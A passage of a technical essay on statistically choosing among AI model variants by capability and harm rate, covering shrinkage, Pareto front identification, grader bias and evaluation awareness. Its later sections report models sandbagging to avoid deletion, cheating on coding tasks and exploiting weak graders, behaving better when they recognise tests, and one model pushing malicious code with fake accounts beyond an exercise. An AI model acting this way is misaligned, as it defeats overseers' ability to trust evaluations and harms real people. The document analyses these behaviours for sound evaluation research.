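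In the running example at an exchange rate of 3, the mean weighted score of the six variants is 62.8, and s² is about 6.7. Shrinkage lowers C's score from 66.7 to 65.5 and E's from 65.3 to 64.3. C's lead narrows from 1.4 to 1.2 points, and the order of all six variants stays the same. When every variant has taken a test of the same size, shrinkage usually corrects the reported scores without changing which variant is chosen.

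Correcting for sampling error can change which variant is chosen when the variants are tested on different numbers of prompts. Suppose a group of variants has an average harm rate of 2%, and the true rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. One variant has a measured rate of 1.0% on 1,000 prompts, and another has 0.5% on 200. Shrinking both rates toward the group average, and using that average to calculate the standard errors, gives estimates of about 1.6% for the first and 1.8% for the second. The first is therefore likely to be the less harmful variant, even though its measured rate is higher.

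Shrinking towards the group mean assumes that the mean is a sensible guess for each variant. A to F differ in harm by design, so their average of 2.2% is a poor guess for A. The formula partly allows for this, since the large spread makes α nearly 1 and leaves A at about 0.4%, but shrinkage then corrects almost none of the sampling error in the harm rates. For variants made by changing a dial setting, it would make more sense to fit a smooth curve of harm against the setting and shrink each variant towards the curve. With only six variants, any estimate of s is also rough.

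Instead of assuming a formula, a program can learn how much scores overstate performance. Cattelani and Fortino (2023), in *Dual-stage optimizer for systematic overestimation adjustment applied to multi-objective genetic algorithms*, did this in a search for small sets of genes that identify cancer subtypes or predict survival. The program works in three steps:

1. It runs the search on part of the data and scores the resulting gene sets on the rest, which shows how much each one was overestimated.
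2. It trains a second model to predict that overestimation from the original score, the score's standard deviation and the number of genes.
3. It runs the search again and subtracts the predicted overestimation from every score before comparing gene sets.

Cattelani and Fortino tried this in eight set-ups on kidney and breast cancer data. When the second model was based on decision trees, the program's performance estimates improved in all eight, but the gene sets it found were not significantly better. Support vector regression, a smoother model, gave better gene sets in seven of the eight, as did subtracting the median overestimation from every score. The subtraction result is puzzling because subtracting the same amount from every score can't change which gene sets dominate which. The improvement may have come from how the program spreads its search, from how they measured the quality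 of a front, or from chance. The study gives stronger evidence that adjustment improves performance estimates than that it improves the choice of gene sets.

A developer could build a similar correction from its archive by recording how much each earlier variant's score changed between the selection set and the fresh set. The correction would need many variants and a stable test.

Shrunken or adjusted scores suit a weighted sum because they give a more realistic estimate of what users will get. On a chart, they move variants that stand out through luck closer to the others. This also makes the knee look a little less attractive, though it can't show whether the knee is C or E. Adjusted scores should not replace the test for a harm limit, since a corrected harm rate of 1.9% doesn't guarantee that the true rate is below 2%.

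### Stricter rules for accepting a variant

A developer can also refuse to act on small leads. Suppose it has already released E and will switch to C only if C's lead is significant at the 5% level. With a standard error of 2.7 points, C would need a lead of about 4.5 points. C leads by only 1.4, so the developer keeps E. If the developer has no other reason to favour E, switching would be better, because the expected regret is 1.9 points from keeping E and 0.5 from switching.

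Hu and Tang found a similar loss in practice. In the pre-registered study with 16 selection items, requiring significance at the 5% level lowered question classification accuracy by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one, compared with keeping any rewrite that scored better. Choosing on half the items and confirming on the other half averaged 1.6 points lower, and using a threshold based on earlier pilot runs averaged 2.1 points lower. Neither of these average differences was statistically significant, but they don't support the stricter rules. One possible reason is that the current instructions had usually won partly by luck on the same items, so a new rewrite already had to beat an inflated score even without a stricter rule.

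The right threshold depends on how good new variants usually are. If they are on average m points worse than the current one, and their true scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of s, the best rule for a single decision is to switch when the measured lead exceeds

m × e² / s²,

where e is now the standard error of the lead. With m = 1, s = 2 and e = 2.7, the threshold is 1.8 points. With m = 0 it is zero, and the developer should take the variant with the better score. A developer can estimate m and s from its past variants, which is a better basis for a threshold than the conventional 5%.

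Strictness makes more sense for a harm limit than for a weighted sum, because a developer who sets a limit has already judged that releasing a variant over it is worse than rejecting one below it. A weighted sum doesn't include that judgement. If switching wrongly would be worse than missing an improvement, for instance because E has a good safety record with real users and C has none, the developer should include a penalty for switching in the score.

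When people choose from a chart, a minimum lead is useful mainly for identifying ties. The decision maker can commit beforehand to treating two variants as tied if the lead is smaller than its standard error, and to choosing the less harmful one. At an exchange rate of 3, C and E would count as tied, and the rule would select C. The rule also limits how far a manager who wants E can use a point or two of luck to justify choosing it.

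## Which further tests would change the decision

The approaches also differ in how much more testing they need to settle the choice. Under a harm limit, a few thousand more responses from the right variant may be enough. Mapping the whole front can take fifty times as many, most of which would not affect which variant the developer releases.

### Finding the whole front

Pareto set identification is the task of finding the true front with few tests and a known chance of error. If Ŝ is the answer and S is the true front, the method must satisfy

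P(Ŝ = S) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the allowed probability of any mistake, such as 5%.

Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2023), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Relaxed Pareto Set Identification*, describe an algorithm that uses the results so far to choose each new test. It keeps a confidence interval for the difference between every two options on every measure. The intervals are wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all of them are correct throughout the search. Each round has three steps:

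1. Among the options not yet confirmed as front members, pick the one that would be hardest to dominate if the most favourable values in its intervals were true.
2. Find the rival most likely to dominate it.
3. Test whichever of the two has had fewer tests.

If the candidate is F, for example, the rival is E, because only one point of capability keeps F on the front. The algorithm stops when it has confirmed that each option on the measured front beats each rival on at least one measure, and that each option off the front has a rival that beats it on every measure.

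Small gaps make a front hard to identify, because the number of tests grows with the inverse square of the gap. Suppose the selection-set scores in the running example are exactly right. To have a 90% chance of confirming a lead of Δ at the 5% level, the developer needs about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (v₁ + v₂) / Δ²

items per variant, where v₁ and v₂ are the values of p(1 − p) for the two variants. The three hardest comparisons are:

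| Comparison | Lead | Items needed per variant |
|---|---|---|
| C more capable than D | 1 point | 36,000 useful tasks |
| F more capable than E | 1 point | 33,000 useful tasks |
| B less harmful than C | 0.3 points | 18,000 harmful prompts |

With two variants in each comparison, the total is about 170,000 responses. The algorithm may need a different number, but any method needs many responses to detect a small gap.

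Kone and colleagues assume that each test gives a score on every measure. A developer can instead save money by running useful tasks and harmful prompts separately, since F's place on the front depends on its capability and B's depends on its harm rate.

### Ignoring small differences

Few developers care whether C is one point more capable than D or one point less, so they may not need to identify the front exactly. Kone and colleagues describe three easier goals. The answer may include options that would be on the front if all their scores were better by a tolerance ε. It may leave out a front member if it includes another option within a second tolerance of that member on every measure. Or the search may stop once it has found a chosen number of front members.

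Tolerating small capability differences can save a lot of testing. With a tolerance of 2 points, the developer can drop D once it has shown that D is at most 2 points more capable than C and that C is less harmful. If C is truly 1 point more capable, the developer has to confirm a capability margin of 3 points instead of 1, which takes about 4,000 useful tasks per variant instead of 36,000.

Kone and colleagues tested the easier goals on 2,000 random problems, each with five options and two measures. With an allowed error of 10% and a very small ε, it took about 151,000 tests on average to find the whole front, about 40,000 to find two members, and 811 to find one. In another experiment, raising the second tolerance from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the number of tests by up to 86%, and the answers still contained more than 90% of the front.

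The figure of 811 is less useful to a developer than it looks, because the algorithm may return whichever front member is easiest to confirm. In the running example, that would probably be E, which a 2% harm limit rules out.

### Spending a fixed budget

A developer may instead have a fixed number of tests and want the fewest mistakes. Methods for this problem, which belongs to ranking and selection, are called fixed-budget methods. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2021) contrasts them with fixed-precision methods, which aim for a set error probability with as few samples as possible. These usually need an indifference zone, the smallest difference worth detecting, because no finite test can reliably separate two options that are almost equal.

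Feldman and Hunter (2018), in *SCORE Allocations for Bi-objective Ranking and Selection*, distinguish two errors in estimating the front. Misclassification by exclusion drops a front member, and misclassification by inclusion keeps a dominated option. On the earlier estimates, dropping D has a 31% chance of being an exclusion error, and keeping F has a 31% chance of being an inclusion error. Under a harm limit, keeping F would at most mean running some extra prompts, while dropping D could mean releasing a less capable variant. *Bi-objective Ranking and Selection Using Stochastic Kriging* (2022) notes that work on optimising noisy simulations often neglects both errors and treats the measured front as the true one.

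Feldman and Hunter's method gives more tests to options on the front and to dominated options close to it. A dominated option's share is inversely proportional to its squared distance from the front, after allowing for noise, so an option twice as far away gets a quarter as many tests. They recommend the method for 20 to 10,000 options, so it suits a large set of merges better than six variants. *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation for Multi-Objective Ranking and Selection Under Bernoulli Distribution* (Zhao, Jin and Lee, 2022) studies the same kind of problem for yes-or-no outcomes, the form that harm labels usually take.

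Xue, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits*, tried a fixed-budget method on language models. Each option combined a model with a prompting style and other settings, and the two measures were accuracy and speed. In each phase, the method tests the undecided options equally often, accepts or rejects the one whose status is clearest, and divides the remaining budget among the rest. It extends an elimination method from Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2023), in *Bandit Pareto Set Identification*, who proved that the earlier method's chance of error falls exponentially as the budget grows.

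The table gives the chance of getting the front wrong at the largest budget, over 500 replays of stored results with 14 options.

| Question set | Phased elimination | Equal testing |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 14.8% | 27.0% |

Testing all options equally was competitive at the smallest budgets, where early eliminations depend on very noisy scores. Xue and colleagues used only 14 options in this experiment because the full sets of 108 and 132 contained many ties or near-ties. A developer with dozens of neighbouring checkpoints would have the same problem, and allocating tests better would not solve it.

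Noise can also misdirect a developer that is still producing variants. Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2021) show in *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* that a search can waste evaluations around designs that scored well by luck if it treats the measured front as true. Their method instead averages over many plausible fronts.

### Testing only what the decision depends on

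A developer with a harm limit doesn't need to measure the whole front. In the earlier test on 1,000 fresh prompts, A and B were clearly below the 2% limit, and E and F were clearly above it. C gave 12 harmful responses, so it passed at the 5% significance level but would have failed at the 1% level. If the developer wants the stricter standard, it should test C on new prompts.

For a variant with true harm rate p, the number of prompts that gives a 90% chance of passing at the 1% level is about

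n = [2.326√(0.02 × 0.98) + 1.282√(p(1 − p))]² / (0.02 − p)².

| C's true harm rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2,100 |
| 1.2% | 3,400 |
| 1.5% | 9,300 |
| 1.8% | 62,000 |

C's harm rate of 1.1% on the selection set is probably too low because of the winner's curse, so the 1.2% measured on fresh prompts is better for planning. With 3,400 new prompts, C passes if it gives at most 49 harmful responses. This would be the second attempt to pass C, so the developer has to count the chance of error in both attempts. If each has at most a 1% chance of wrongly passing C, the total chance is at most 2%.

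Releasing C instead of B would gain four points of capability, or 400,000 solved tasks a month at the traffic assumed earlier. That gain easily justifies testing with 3,400 prompts, but 62,000 might be too many if experts have to write them. The developer can set a maximum number of prompts in advance and release B if C has not passed by the time they reach it.

D's measured harm rate is exactly at the 2% limit, so its true rate has roughly an even chance of being under it. D also has a 31% chance of being more capable than C. But knowing D's true scores would raise the capability of the released model by only about 0.2 points on average. Showing that D is under the limit would take about 15,000 prompts if its true harm rate were 1.6%, and about 250,000 if it were 1.9%. The developer should keep D in the archive but use the available prompts to test C.

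A weighted sum can require much more testing. At an exchange rate of 3, C leads E by 1.4 points. Confirming a true lead of that size would take about 33,000 useful tasks and 33,000 harmful prompts for each variant. Choosing C now has an expected regret of only 0.5 points, which is also the most that perfect information could gain on average. More testing is worthwhile only if it costs less than that gain is worth.

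A decision maker choosing from a chart should first say which variants they are hesitating between. If they would never release F, its lead over E is irrelevant to the decision.

*Pareto Set Identification With Posterior Sampling* (Kone, Jourdan and Kaufmann, 2024) describes an algorithm that draws plausible sets of true scores and stops testing when none of a specified number of draws changes the front. To check any of these decisions, a developer could apply its own release rule to each draw and count how often the chosen variant changes. Further tests are unlikely to matter if the choice almost never changes, and if it changes often, the draws show which scores are responsible. The paper's proof covers only the front, so a developer with a harm limit would still need the formal test before release.

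### Comparing variants on the same items

All the sample sizes for comparing two variants assumed independent errors. If both variants take the same test, the developer can compare them item by item. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference as

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard errors and r is the correlation between the variants' item scores. The correlation is positive if the variants tend to succeed and fail on the same items. For C and D on useful tasks, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error from 2.06 to 1.46 points. The developer would then need 18,000 tasks per variant instead of 36,000 to confirm C's one-point lead.

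A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the paired standard error of the difference is about the same as one model's standard error. The formula gives that result when r is 0.5 and the two models are equally noisy. The correlation may be higher between variants of one model. Pairing doesn't help C pass the harm limit, though, because that test compares C with a fixed number.

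Averaging repeated answers to each question can reduce noise further. Wang distinguishes prediction noise, which arises when a model gives different answers to the same question, from data noise, which arises from the choice of questions. In paired comparisons, prediction noise is usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an ordinary comparison of two typical models needs a difference of about 11 points for significance at the 5% level. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

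New items are still better than repeats if the developer can get them. With n items and K answers to each, the variance of an average score is

(V + W/K) / n,

where V is the variation between items and W is the average randomness of the answers. For a fixed total of N = nK answers, this equals (KV + W)/N, which is smallest when K is 1. Repeats are useful when items are scarce, as expert-written prompts about weapons may be. In an example of Miller's in which difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per item cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number can cut it by more than two-thirds.

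Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. A lower temperature changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the variation between items. It would be especially bad in a harm test, because it could hide harmful responses that users would sometimes get at the normal setting.

### Prompts that come in groups

Harmful prompts often come in groups, such as ten wordings of one request. If a variant refuses one wording, it will probably refuse most of the others, so ten wordings provide less information than ten separate requests. Several answers to one prompt form a group too. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlation within groups to the ordinary error. The table shows their effect on three tests of Anthropic models.

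| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |

For groups of equal size m with a correlation of r between members, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r.

Suppose C's 3,400 prompts are really 340 requests, each in ten wordings, and results for wordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the estimated harm rate is then 3.7 times what it would be with independent prompts, so the 3,400 prompts provide only as much information as about 920 independent ones. The developer would need about 12,600 prompts in groups of ten to get the precision it planned for. The binomial p-value would also be too small, because it assumes independent prompts, and this could let a variant over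 the limit pass.

This mistake may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. A standard error half its proper size makes a test look four times as large as it is. The paper corrects for this by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates clustered standard errors and the number of items a comparison needs. For a harm limit, the simplest safe option is to use one randomly chosen wording of each request and keep the binomial test.

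### Harms too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a variant gives no harmful responses to n independent prompts. If its true harm rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives an upper limit of about

p = 3/n

at 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A perfect result on 1,000 prompts is therefore compatible with a harm rate of 0.3%. With 50,000 harmful requests a month, that would be 150 harmful responses. The same rule gives the 30,000 prompts mentioned earlier for a rate of 1 in 10,000, or five a month.

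*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a more efficient way to find rare harmful answers to a given prompt. In the paper's tests, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response. The number of answers can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after 1,000 answers to each request.

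Their method, importance sampling, works as follows:

1. Make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely.
2. Adjust the unsafe version to stay close to the original, for example by returning to the original model after the first few words.
3. Generate answers with the unsafe version and label the harmful ones.
4. Weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, and average over all the answers.

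Suppose the unsafe version gives 50 harmful answers out of 500, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's estimated risk is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 answers, on average, to produce one harmful answer. In tests on five small open models, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling.

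The method requires access to the model's weights, so most outside auditors can't use it. It also needs a grader that recognises harmful answers, and an unsafe version of the model that produces the kinds of harmful answer the original might give. If the unsafe version almost never produces one kind, the estimate can be too low without any warning. The accuracy comparison left out prompts that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples, so it provides little evidence about risks much below 1 in 10,000. The experiments covered only single-turn conversations with models that don't reason before answering.

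The savings apply to repeated answers to one prompt, but a harm limit covers many prompts. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could greatly change the risk. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised Phi-4's estimated risk from about one in a million to 19%. They could predict the worst risk in a set of reworded requests from a separate sample, but they had split the wordings at random, so both sets contained versions of the same requests. Predicting risk on entirely new requests would be harder.

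A developer could use the method to find severe risks that a test with one answer per prompt would miss, and to decide which variants need more testing. The developer would still need a broad set of fresh prompts to show that the chosen variant meets its harm limit.

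## What happens when the harm test itself is wrong

The approaches to choosing a variant also differ in how badly they fail when measured harm is low but actual harm is not. Testing on fresh prompts helps protect the developer from choosing a variant that scored well by chance, but it doesn't help if the grader overlooks some harmful responses, the prompts are unlike real requests, or the model behaves better because it recognises the test.

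### Bias and noise

For a variant x, write

m(x) = h(x) + b(x) + e(x),

where m is the measured harm rate and h is the true harm rate in actual use. The noise e is sampling error, and the bias b is systematic error, which more prompts do not reduce. A negative bias flatters the variant.

A developer that picks the lowest m picks the lowest total of all three, so the chosen variant tends to have a bias that understates its harm as well as a lucky random error. Suppose the biases of the ten variants with a true harm rate of 2% have a standard deviation of 0.5 points (again an invented figure). The table shows the average results for the variant with the lowest score.

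| Prompts per variant | Score that won | Winner's score on fresh prompts | Winner's true harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2% |

With 1,000 prompts, retesting the chosen variant on a fresh set removes the luck but leaves a bias of 0.6 points. With 100,000 prompts there is hardly any luck left, so the variant whose harm is most understated by the test's bias is nearly always chosen, and that bias averages 0.8 points. The fresh score then agrees with the first one because both understate the harm by the same bias.

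If the variants' true harm rates differ, a longer test still improves the choice, but it doesn't remove the test's bias. Suppose the true rates also vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The chosen variant's true rate then averages 1.54% with 1,000 prompts and 1.46% with unlimited prompts. With unlimited prompts and no bias, it would average 1.23%.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses a similar split between bias and noise to analyse hiring panels, peer review and language models that grade other models. An error that shifts every score equally doesn't change the ranking, but it can change who passes a fixed threshold. A shared bias is therefore most dangerous when model variants are chosen under a harm limit. If every measured harm rate is one percentage point too low, a weighted sum still picks the same variant, but a 2% limit lets through variants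 with true harm rates of up to 3%. A bias that differs between variants can lead every method to choose the wrong one.

### Grader error

Suppose a grader catches a share s of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. The measured harm rate is then, apart from noise,

m = sh + f(1 − h), which gives h = (m − f) / (s − f).

C's measured rate on fresh prompts was 1.2%. If the grader flags 0.3% of harmless responses and catches 80% of harmful ones, C's true rate is about 1.1%, because the false flags and the misses nearly cancel. If C tends to bury dangerous details in long, cautious answers and the grader catches only half of its harmful responses, the true rate is about 1.8%. Two variants with the same score can therefore have quite different harm rates if one writes answers that are harder to grade.

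A developer can estimate s and f by having people relabel some responses. Estimating f takes little relabeling, but estimating s takes a lot because the missed responses are mixed in with the others that passed. In the second case above, people would have to read about 110 passed responses to find one that the grader missed. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) faced this problem with an automated monitor for cheating. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had identified by hand. It still describes its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

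People can make the same mistakes as automated graders. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming through attempts by Claude Fable 5.2 that a grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations made the grader look faulty, but a closer look showed that the numbers in them differed slightly from those in the model's code, and the difference mattered.

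Adding graders helps less than one might expect if they share a bias. Arbuzov shows that k judges whose biases have a correlation of ρ remove bias only as well as

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.9, twelve judges are worth about 1.1. Their random disagreements do average out, falling to 29% of one judge's, so the panel looks far more precise while staying almost as biased. Two different graders may be more useful than twelve similar ones. With a correlation of 0.2, two are worth about 1.7.

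Graders can also disagree because harm has more than one dimension. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scored harmful material from 23 models in two ways. An automated scorer graded each item from 0 to 1, and a language model compared pairs of items and chose the more harmful. The two measures correlated at only 0.41, so a developer could get a different ranking of variants by changing the scorer. The low correlation doesn't show that either measure is wrong, because they aren't meant to measure exactly the same thing.

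### Prompts unlike real use

A measured harm rate is an average over the test's mix of prompts, and real users may send a different mix. Suppose, again with invented figures, that C gives harmful responses to 0.6% of plain requests and 3% of requests hidden inside a longer task. C scores 1.2% on a test where a quarter of the prompts are hidden requests, but its harm rate in real use is 1.8% if half of the harmful requests users send are hidden. A variant that scored 1.3% on both types would look worse than C in the test but be safer in use. A developer with per-prompt results can correct for this by reweighting the types to match real use, provided it can estimate the real mix and the test includes every type that matters.

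A harm test can easily leave out some types of request. Ma and colleagues gave each model an ordinary-looking job, such as evaluating a classifier that detects harmful text, that required it to write its own test cases. They did not ask for harmful material directly or use prompts designed to get past safeguards, but every model they tested produced harmful material in all 15 of their categories. A harm test made up only of direct requests would miss this, and a variant trained to refuse such requests might look much safer than it is.

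Artificial prompts can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) applied linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes could separate test prompts from prompts in real use, and they correctly classified current safety tests. The model's activations therefore contained the information it would need to behave differently in a test, but this doesn't establish that the model used that information.

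### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full abilities, for example by giving it good tools and trying many prompts. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. This error matters most for severe harms, because developers judge the risk of those harms largely by the model's abilities.

In a preliminary evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities with these tasks and said it would need more hard ones. It concluded, partly from trends and information from Anthropic, that the model was roughly in line with expectations.

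Poor tools can also lower a model's score on a harm test. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a biology trial in which teams of experts worked with Claude Mythos 5.2. No report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but the low scores may partly reflect significant operational problems that teams reported and Anthropic linked to particular products and tools. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed Anthropic's higher threshold for biology but doubts that trials like this would catch a sudden advance beforehand.

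A test can also be too easy to show whether a model is harmful. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a harmful level of manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test appeared to be saturated, with scores near the top.

Harm tests can mislead a comparison of variants if testers have searched harder for failures in some than in others. In a study of its audits, Anthropic warns that failure rates may differ across models partly because it did not find the setup most likely to make each one fail. If testers spend a month finding prompts that defeat C and then run the same prompts on a new variant, the new variant will look safer just because nobody has searched for its weaknesses. The developer should put about the same amount of fresh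 effort into finding each finalist's failures.

A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then failed the test on purpose to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. Trying harder to elicit that model's abilities might not have revealed them, because it failed on purpose only after recognising what the test was for.

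### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers measure it in several ways, and the results are easy to confuse.

| Model | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Correctly identified a test | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Disclosed that it thought it was in a test | 2.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release version | Considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |
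| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Awareness appeared to shape a choice | 43% |

The Opus 4.6 figures, reported by IAPS, come from tests by the UK institute. The previous model identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. Opus 4.6 therefore recognized tests more often but disclosed this less often, so a developer that only searched transcripts for remarks about testing would have wrongly concluded that test awareness was falling.

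The 96% figure is from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026). Considering the possibility of a test is a weak criterion, because a cautious model might also consider it in real use and still behave the same way in both cases.

The 43% figure uses a stricter standard. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an investigator with access to the model's internal activations review each transcript from an automated audit. A judge model then scored the evidence from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema finds Anthropic's wording confusing, and notes that the system card gives little or no information about whether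 awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A developer needs that information to correct a harm rate.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

To test whether AI agents cheat on programming tasks, peralice ran two models on a task with an obvious but forbidden shortcut. Some runs opened with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the others left that line out.

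| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line doubled Fable 5.2's lead, from 23 points to 46. This is a clear example of a bias that differs between two models, though it comes from a single task and a couple of days' work that peralice calls very tentative. It is also unclear how much of the 23-point lead without the line arose because Fable 5.2 recognised the trap unaided. On a benchmark of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also exploited the flaws in an ordinary benchmark task not designed as a trap, and peralice has the impression that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. If so, most of its advantage on the trap benchmark comes from recognising traps.

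Evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with internet access left on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the most severe case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

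In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used simulated copies of the exercise to test whether this behaviour could be explained by the model thinking everyone involved was simulated. Mythos 5 often did reason that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that testers should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. For a developer choosing a variant, this means counting such responses as harmful.

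Good behaviour in a harm test is harder to interpret than bad behaviour, because the model may behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the follow-up tests, and that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or to awareness of being tested. Similarly, Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception.

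Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely, partly because the company's alignment tests have not found any. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, but claims that awareness only partially undermines the tests. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disputes that claim, arguing that awareness would undermine the tests much more if a model really were dangerously misaligned. This is a strong objection, because the tests exist to detect that case. Awareness matters little if a model is safe, but a dangerous model that recognised the tests would have a reason to pass them.

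### When awareness rises with capability

Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing their evaluation awareness. If more capable variants also recognise tests more often, harm will appear to rise more slowly along the front than it really does. Suppose a variant recognises a share a of the harmful prompts as tests and never gives a harmful response to those. If it would recognise nothing as a test in real use, its true harm rate is

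h = m / (1 − a).

The table applies this to the fresh-prompt results, with invented values of a.

| Variant | Capability score | Measured harm rate | Prompts recognised as tests | Harm rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.6% |
| B | 66% | 0.9% | 15% | 1.1% |
| C | 70% | 1.2% | 20% | 1.5% |
| E | 74% | 3.3% | 50% | 6.6% |
| F | 75% | 6.1% | 70% | 20.3% |

Going from C to E adds 2.1 points of measured harm but 5.1 points of true harm. At an exchange rate of 1, E scores higher than C using measured harm (70.7 to 68.8) but lower using the harm rates in use (67.4 to 68.5). With a 4.5% harm limit, E would pass the ordered test despite a true harm rate of 6.6%.

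Some evidence suggests that awareness rises with capability. The newest and strongest of the four models in Anthropic's comparison has the highest share. But Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable than its Opus and Mythos models, voiced awareness significantly more often than earlier models, so training seems to matter too. These figures compare different models, so they provide little guidance about six variants of one model. A developer would have to measure awareness for each variant.

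### Selecting on an alignment test

Alignment researchers disagree about how far a developer can trust a variant chosen because it passed an alignment test, which measures whether a model reliably pursues the goals its developer intended. Training a model until it passes is risky because a small change may teach a misaligned model to pass without making it aligned. Some researchers argue that discarding models that fail is much safer.

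Suppose a developer has a long list of training methods, and 10% of them produce an aligned model. The test is right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned ones, 90 also pass. A model that passes is therefore aligned with probability

90 / (90 + 90) = 50%.

If the developer instead trains each model to pass the test, nearly all may pass, and the probability that a passing model is aligned may stay near 10%. Selection keeps the test informative because the developer produces each model without regard to the test.

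The benefit depends heavily on what share of models are aligned and how much more often they pass than misaligned ones. If 1% of models are aligned, and they are twice as likely to pass, a passing model has a 2% probability of being aligned. Evaluation awareness reduces the benefit by helping misaligned models pass. Suppose misaligned models recognise the test 80% of the time, the rate at which Opus 4.6 identified tests, and always pass when they do. Then 82% of misaligned models pass instead of 10%, and in the first example the probability that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to about 11%.

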